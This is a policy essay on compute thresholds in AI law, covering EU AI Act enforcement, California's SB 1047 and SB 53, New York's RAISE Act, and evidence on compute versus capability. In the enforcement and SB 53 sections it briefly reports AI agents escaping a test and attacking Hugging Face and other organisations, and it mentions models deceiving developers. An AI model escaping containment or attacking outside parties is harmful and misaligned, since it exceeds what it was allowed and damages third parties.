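Later adjustments usually add only around 1 per cent to a model's compute, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork. The Commission chose that figure because it expects so much extra training to change a model significantly, which may well be true. But the threshold is less convincing as a measure of danger, since researchers have removed the safety training from published models with tiny amounts of compute.

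### Measuring and checking the number

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to work on questions the act had left open. One of the resulting studies, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, recommends that providers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for a large run, and count all compute that directly shapes the finished model unless a specific exclusion applies. The study does not represent the Commission's views, but the Commission's guidelines are similar on both points.

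Checking what a company declares is the harder problem. The study suggests comparing two estimates of compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. A company that wanted to hide half of its compute would have to falsify both sets of records so that they still agreed.

Comparing records does not help with undeclared training runs. For those, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Monitoring would be especially difficult for the EU, because most of the clusters that can train frontier models are outside its territory. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers.

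The team acknowledges that outsiders know little. Of the companies that had recently released models trained to reason at length, only China's DeepSeek had described its methods in detail, and parts of the study rely on informal conversations with company employees. The team also says it would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. One reason is that developers now gain more of a model's ability after the main training run, or when the model answers questions, which weakens the link between compute and capability.

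### How many models are above the line

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The 10^25 threshold had already stopped doing that when the duties began. Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above it in mid-2025, and that count is certainly too low by now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the line in the following months. Epoch's projection for models above 10^26 also suggests that the count will rise, since all of those models are above the European line too.

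*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 by the end of 2028. It also finds that a threshold defined relative to the largest training run of the time would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. A relative threshold would therefore stay close to what the Joint Research Centre's experts want. But a company would not know for certain whether its model was covered until it knew what its rivals were training.

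France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A threshold that only the largest companies reach would clearly benefit Mistral, the leading French developer, which is much smaller than its American rivals. But the case for revision doesn't depend on national interest. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter and wants strict rules for the most dangerous models, also supported changing the threshold and adding a mechanism for rebuttal. The act already allows a rebuttal at the time of notification, so he presumably had a broader one in mind.

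Raising the threshold could exempt some capable models from the duties, because a developer using better methods may match a 2024 frontier model with less compute. The Commission could still designate those models one by one, but that would be slow with a small staff. A low threshold, on the other hand, requires officials to spend time on models that nobody thinks are especially dangerous.

The Commission can change the figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. It planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025. In February 2026 an internal note made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), and lowered the priority of work on other criteria for systemic risk. As of April,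 the Commission had not committed to a change.

Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no such act, so the threshold still appears to be 10^25. There is also no good evidence of a new edition of the guidelines. One law firm's summary on the legal commentary site Mondaq dates them to 18 July 2026, but this looks like a mistake, because the Commission issued them exactly a year earlier. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) confirms the earlier date.

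### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is up to €600 million, compared with the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

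The EU kept these duties while loosening other parts of the act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control to December 2027 or later, and banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the law did not delay the rules on general-purpose models. A European government that wanted to abolish those rules would need a Commission proposal and majorities in both the Parliament and the Council, whereas an American president needed only a signature to revoke the 2023 order.

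The Commission unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to a commentary on Mondaq. In one set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of training data. In the other, it asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on their Article 55 duties, so the compute threshold was already helping to determine what officials asked.

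In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe.

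Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires. But she said the Commission lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Companies can report only what they know, which limits the value of any compute threshold unless officials or outside evaluators can investigate for themselves.

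No fine, formal investigation or order to withdraw a model had become public by early December. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. In an earlier interview, covered by AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggested that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models, a term that usually means evaluators working inside the developer.

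Some European critics think this is too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament and Stuart Russell. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and has its own interest in strict enforcement. The groups want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, starting with how much compute a company has used.

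## From California's vetoed SB 1047 to the state laws that passed

In February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. The bill used the order's thresholds, but the order asked developers for reports, while the bill would have required them to take precautions and let the state sue if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's milder bill, which had the same compute threshold, and New York then rewrote its law to resemble it.

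### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a developer would have reached $100 million at roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. As chips get cheaper, the dollar test would have raised the effective compute threshold each year, which partly addresses the worry that a fixed threshold ends up covering a whole industry. A company that trained an existing covered model further would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

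Developers above the line had duties at several stages:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping training and every copy they controlled.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
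- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year.
- They had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight. The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

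The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a run with $100 million of compute, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill required reasonable care, so a developer that took sensible precautions would not have been liable merely because something went wrong. Wiener had softened the bill that August, dropping a proposed regulatory division and criminal penalties for perjury.

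Publishers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, still had reason to object. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, but the duty to prevent critical harm also covered copies that other people had modified using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that published its weights would have had to consider what other people might do with them.

### The alliances and the votes

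The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was likely to cross the threshold. After the August changes, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

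OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. So did some of California's best-known Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, opposed it, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California, among them Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto it if it reached him. The eight argued that national security risks were a federal matter and that the bill would hurt open-source developers. The CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, said the bill would have put California's position as a centre of innovation at "tremendous risk".

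Republicans had little influence on the result. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracker's page, lists the 48 Assembly members who voted yes in August, of whom 46 were Democrats and two, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were Republicans. Sixteen members voted no and 15 did not vote. The Senate approved the final text by 30 votes to 9, when Republicans held nine seats. An earlier Senate vote, in May, was 32–1, with seven senators not voting. Democrats then held 32 seats, so they could have supplied all the yes votes.

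Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 votes, more than the 27 needed, but its 48 votes in the Assembly fell short of the required 54. The legislature did not attempt an override, and it has not overridden a governor since about 1980.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not claim that the risks were imaginary or that states should leave them to Congress. He objected to the bill's design, and some of his objections are much stronger than others.

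Newsom first argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a sound criticism of compute thresholds, and Biden's order had addressed it by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data. But it is a reason to widen the bill, and Newsom did not propose a wider one. The law he signed a year later has the same threshold of 10^26.

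Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions". A developer whose model only answered customer emails would indeed have needed the same safety plan and audit. But the criticism is weaker against a bill about catastrophes, where the test was whether a model could contribute to critical harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using it in a high-risk setting in Newsom's sense, and a developer releasing a general model can't know how people will use it.

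SB 1047 already went some way toward meeting Governor Newsom's demand that rules keep pace with the technology. It would have required a state agency to update the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. This flexibility was limited, because the agency could not have dropped the $100 million test or replaced compute with another measure, but few AI laws anywhere had more.

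Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. In 2024 there was little evidence of models contributing to mass harm, and he was right that the bill's supporters relied heavily on forecasts. He said the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he did not explain what lesser evidence would be enough. He also did not mention the industry's campaign. In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, Gluck (2024) notes "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley, and earlier in the month of the veto Newsom had said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source development.

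The sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. They pointed out that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were based in California, a figure Newsom had used in his veto message as a reason for care. Wiener said the decision left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had followed the bill closely, answered the message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. In his view, the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the bill's safety plan, and describes the law that came next very well, but it leaves out the bill's audits, shutdown capability and ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

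Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that advises legislators, predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that other states would copy or adapt SB 1047. New York did so within months.

### The California Report on thresholds

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, to advise the state. Their group published its final advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill but gave legislators a detailed assessment of thresholds.

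They compared possible measures by asking when a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Like Heim and Koessler, they saw an advantage in training compute because developers can know it early enough to be useful. A rule about handling training data, for example, does little good if a developer learns only after release that it applied. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, because somebody has to monitor the chips.

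Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". They thought that if legislators used compute at all, it might work best as a first filter, the same limited role that Heim and Koessler give it. Compute was, in their view, perhaps still the most attractive of the measures based on cost, because dataset size and money are harder to compare between companies. They also advised legislators to provide a way to replace the measure as well as update the threshold. They treated SB 1047 as having a $100 million threshold, which is only half of the bill's definition.

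The group was even more skeptical of classifying developers by general company characteristics. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm could build an influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are small by headcount. A huge company in another industry might fall under the rules just for experimenting with AI. But the group acknowledged that an exemption based on revenue or headcount could be appropriate if legislators wanted to protect start-ups.

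### SB 53: the same threshold with lighter duties

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A revenue test replaces SB 1047's $100 million cost test. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

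The law therefore defines frontier developers by the compute they use, and gives those with more revenue more duties. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has to publish basic information about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A well-funded lab with little revenue could spend $70 million on a training run and have no further duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this might require another law. Newsom had made nearly the same point when he vetoed SB 1047.

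Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

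SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for the framework, so a developer can commit to little. It can also change its commitments later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, making false statements or failing to report. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is €15 million.

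SB 53 dropped several parts of SB 1047: the duty to be able to shut a model down, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the customer checks by cloud firms, the Board of Frontier Models and the special right to sue for damages. It kept whistleblower protection, though mainly for employees who work on safety risks. It also weakened the power to update the compute threshold. A state department reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, but the legislature must pass a new law to change them. This makes SB 53 worse at keeping pace with technology than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed for failing to do so.

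The definition of an incident also narrowed. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI models injured nobody. It would have had a reasonable chance of meeting SB 1047's definition, but it is doubtful that it meets SB 53's.

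Supporters of the law see its modest requirements as strategic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and industry opposition was much quieter than in 2024.

Both of the bill's sponsors were Democrats, but the votes recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) show some Republican support. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025, so at least seven of the ten Republican senators voted yes. That version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. Wiener added the transparency duties in July, and the Senate passed the final text 29–8 in September, a result Democrats could have produced alone. The Assembly passed it 59–7, with 14 members not voting, and the names in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*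 (2025) include at least two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez. Most Assembly Republicans therefore either supported the bill or declined to oppose it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, are Democrats. Industry-funded groups later spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress. The 2025 text was close to SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

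Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the changes in early 2026. The amended act closely follows SB 53, including its $500 million revenue test, and drops the original bill's release ban.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
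| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
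| In force | Vetoed in 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Final votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | On the stricter 2025 text: Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 |

New York's vote is the best evidence of bipartisan support for any of these measures. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans must have voted for the bill, which was then in its stricter version. Some of them may have expected Hochul to weaken it, but there was no party split that might have explained the retreat from strict duties. In both states, Democratic governors under pressure from technology companies insisted on lighter rules after their own party's legislators had approved stricter ones.

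### Which duties have come back

New York restored two things that SB 53 had dropped. Developers there must report a safety incident within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047. The state is also setting up a permanent office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and publish yearly reports, similar to the Board of Frontier Models that California had planned. Neither state has restored SB 1047's release ban or shutdown duty.

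Audit requirements have been harder to pass. One version of SB 53, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators deleted the requirement before the final votes. The law still requires a company to describe how it uses third parties, but the company can comply by describing very little. The amended RAISE Act does not require audits either, although an early draft did.

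Legislators have kept returning to the idea of third-party audits. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted bills in New York and Illinois that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits, and Illinois legislators took up the regulation of frontier developers again in 2026 with SB 315. In California, two bills from the same session as SB 53 addressed the shortage of auditors. As introduced, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required frontier developers to be audited. Both were meant to ensure that there are competent auditors with some independence from the companies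 that pay them, since an audit requirement couldn't do much good without them.

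## How well training compute measures what a model can do

Auditors can examine only the developers that a law covers, and in California, New York and the EU the first test of coverage is training compute. Legislators who use that test assume that more compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Researchers have disputed both assumptions since 2024. Developers have also changed how they build models, in ways that weaken the link between training compute and capability.

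### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best case for using training compute to measure what a model can do. They start from scaling laws, the finding that more training compute predictably lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with a lower loss usually have more abilities. A more capable model could do more damage if misused, and its mistakes matter more because more people rely on it.

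Training compute predicts a model's performance fairly well as long as developers keep the same methods. Meta's Llama 3 models are a good test of this because the company published eight text-only versions, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months in 2024, so its methods had little time to improve. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used these models to estimate how test scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, whose main training run used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's, scored on that trend or slightly above it.

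Heim and Koessler also give the compute threshold a limited role. Test results would determine which safeguards a developer above it needed, and officials could lift any precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best case against compute thresholds two months after Heim and Koessler first published their case for them. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She shows that small models were improving quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

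These comparisons are weaker than they look because they are based on parameter counts, and training compute also depends on how much text the developer uses. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as BLOOM would use as much compute as BLOOM did. Few models of any size had passed 10^25 FLOP when she wrote.

Hooker's better objection is that researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute, but not when a particular ability will appear. Skill at writing code has improved smoothly as compute grew by ten orders of magnitude, while other abilities have improved erratically. A legislator worried about biological weapons needs to know how much compute it takes to train a model that can help make one, and nobody knows. Hooker is also right that no government has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold over a nearby number.

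A more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on Sara Hooker's essay, compares compute with low birth weight, which doctors use as a threshold because its link to harm is well documented. Compute has no such direct link. Two developers may use the same amount of compute, but only one may train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Cohere sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in where regulators set thresholds, but the point is correct.

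Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes the laws, which mostly use compute to select models for closer scrutiny. Their reply addresses false alarms, since tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but not dangerous models below it, which nobody has to test. Four developments have made it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold.

### The same capability for less compute

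Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold in 1 / log10(*r*) years. For example, if it falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach will take 10^25 FLOP about 2.1 years later. If it falls sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

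The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who studied the main training runs of models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, gives a much higher estimate. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after the main run, and tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. The median result was 16-fold a year, while weighting the levels by the analyst's own judgement gave 60-fold.

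| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

These rates are very uncertain. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A tenfold fall would take more than three years at the low end of that interval and about five months at the high end. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so analysts are dividing one estimate by another. Developers that tune their models to popular tests also make progress look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests of 179 models into a single scale, which makes it harder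 for one test to distort the result. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Applying one rate of improvement to training runs of every size is also risky. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), most improvements in method so far have favoured large runs, so only developers with enough compute benefit fully. This matters for Barnett's warning that compute rules would stop working if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU. One A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 FLOP. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would come within that chip's reach in 8.4 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in 2.2 years if it fell 60-fold a year. Both estimates are too short if improvements favour large runs.

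The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. At the same time, abilities that once required a covered model become available in models below the threshold. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what a legislator fears. If the worry is a specific ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the ability is no less dangerous in a model trained with less compute. If the worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise to keep officials focused on the largest new runs, where those abilities will probably appear first.

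Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons to raise or lower the compute threshold. They would raise it, for example, if models above it proved harmless or if it began to burden small developers.

### Training after the main run

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the main run, used 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to a joint article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since learned to get large gains after pre-training from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems step by step.

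OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, showed how little compute those gains could require. OpenAI probably built it by giving GPT-4o extra training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and on hard competition mathematics from 50 to 95 per cent. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered. By one estimate, using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a school mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

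Each GPT model before GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, used far more training compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch AI estimates that new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI faced strong competition, especially in coding, and applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

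GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5, although it was trained with less compute. On the scale built by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the leading models. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16. A regulator who ranked these models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of fivefold a year would have made the largest runs about 56 times bigger over that period. Some of the largest runs in that period produced models that were no better than their rivals. These findings undercut one of the simplest defences of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, argues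 that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

The mismatch between training compute and capability may be temporary. Reinforcement learning used little compute because developers had barely begun to scale it up, and they were increasing its compute about tenfold every three to five months. Epoch AI thought this pace could not last much longer than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, which came out in September 2026. There are already signs that large amounts of reinforcement learning bring smaller gains. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, around 10^26 FLOP, without a clear jump in performance.

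California and the EU count training done after the main run, such as reinforcement learning, towards their compute thresholds. That now looks wiser than Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only the main run. But total compute is still an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training.

### Distillation

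Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. If that ratio held for today's models, a student of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds at that scale, but distillation is common at leading labs. Meta, for instance, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones.

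When a small model is distilled from a larger one, laws typically count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one. Counting both would give every small model distilled from a very large one the same legal status as the original, including models that run on a phone. Synthetic training data raises a similar problem. Generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. Neither counts the compute for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, according to researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

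### Compute at the moment of answering

A user can make some models more capable without further training by letting them reason for longer or try a problem many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. Without searching ahead, the trained program had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. When it searched ahead before each move, its rating was 5,185, far above any human's.

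In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, starts from an estimate that ten times as much inference improves a language model about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. On that estimate, 10,000 times as much inference is worth 81 to 10,000 times as much pre-training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, which does extended research online, may already outperform a system with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training while technically falling below a threshold set at that level.

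Gains from extra inference compute often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and each answer requires paying for that compute again. No company could offer 10,000 times the usual amount to millions of customers. But a person trying to make a weapon may need only a few answers, so the expense protects much less against the misuse that most worries legislators.

The EU's code of practice tells developers to consider inference when they assess a model, but only if the model is already covered. Heavy use of inference can't push a model over the threshold. Tools can also improve a model without adding to its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the company's models much better at programming by giving them access to files and other software.

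### Repairs and what they cost

Developers could also keep a model below a threshold on purpose, so a fixed number isn't enough on its own. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, guided by capability tests. This keeps the rule simple, but lowering the threshold soon extends it to smaller developers. Suppose a regulator wanted to keep covering models with the capabilities that took 10^26 FLOP to reach two years ago. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $8 million of compute at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. If it improves 20-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $175,000, and the rule would cover universities and start-ups.

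Raising the compute threshold, as France and Germany want the EU to do, would leave out models with older but still dangerous abilities. Officials would also have to keep guessing the true rate of progress, and Hooker warns that constant revision would damage their credibility.

She would prefer a threshold that adjusts itself, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 per cent of median income. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on several measures of risk, and could rank specialised models, such as those for biology, separately. Their workload would be predictable, but its size would depend heavily on which models they count. They would examine 10 to 20 models a year if they counted 200, and 50 to 100 if they counted 1,000. Any relative threshold also creates uncertainty for companies, and a model with a dangerous ability would drop out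 of the top group once enough rivals had overtaken it.

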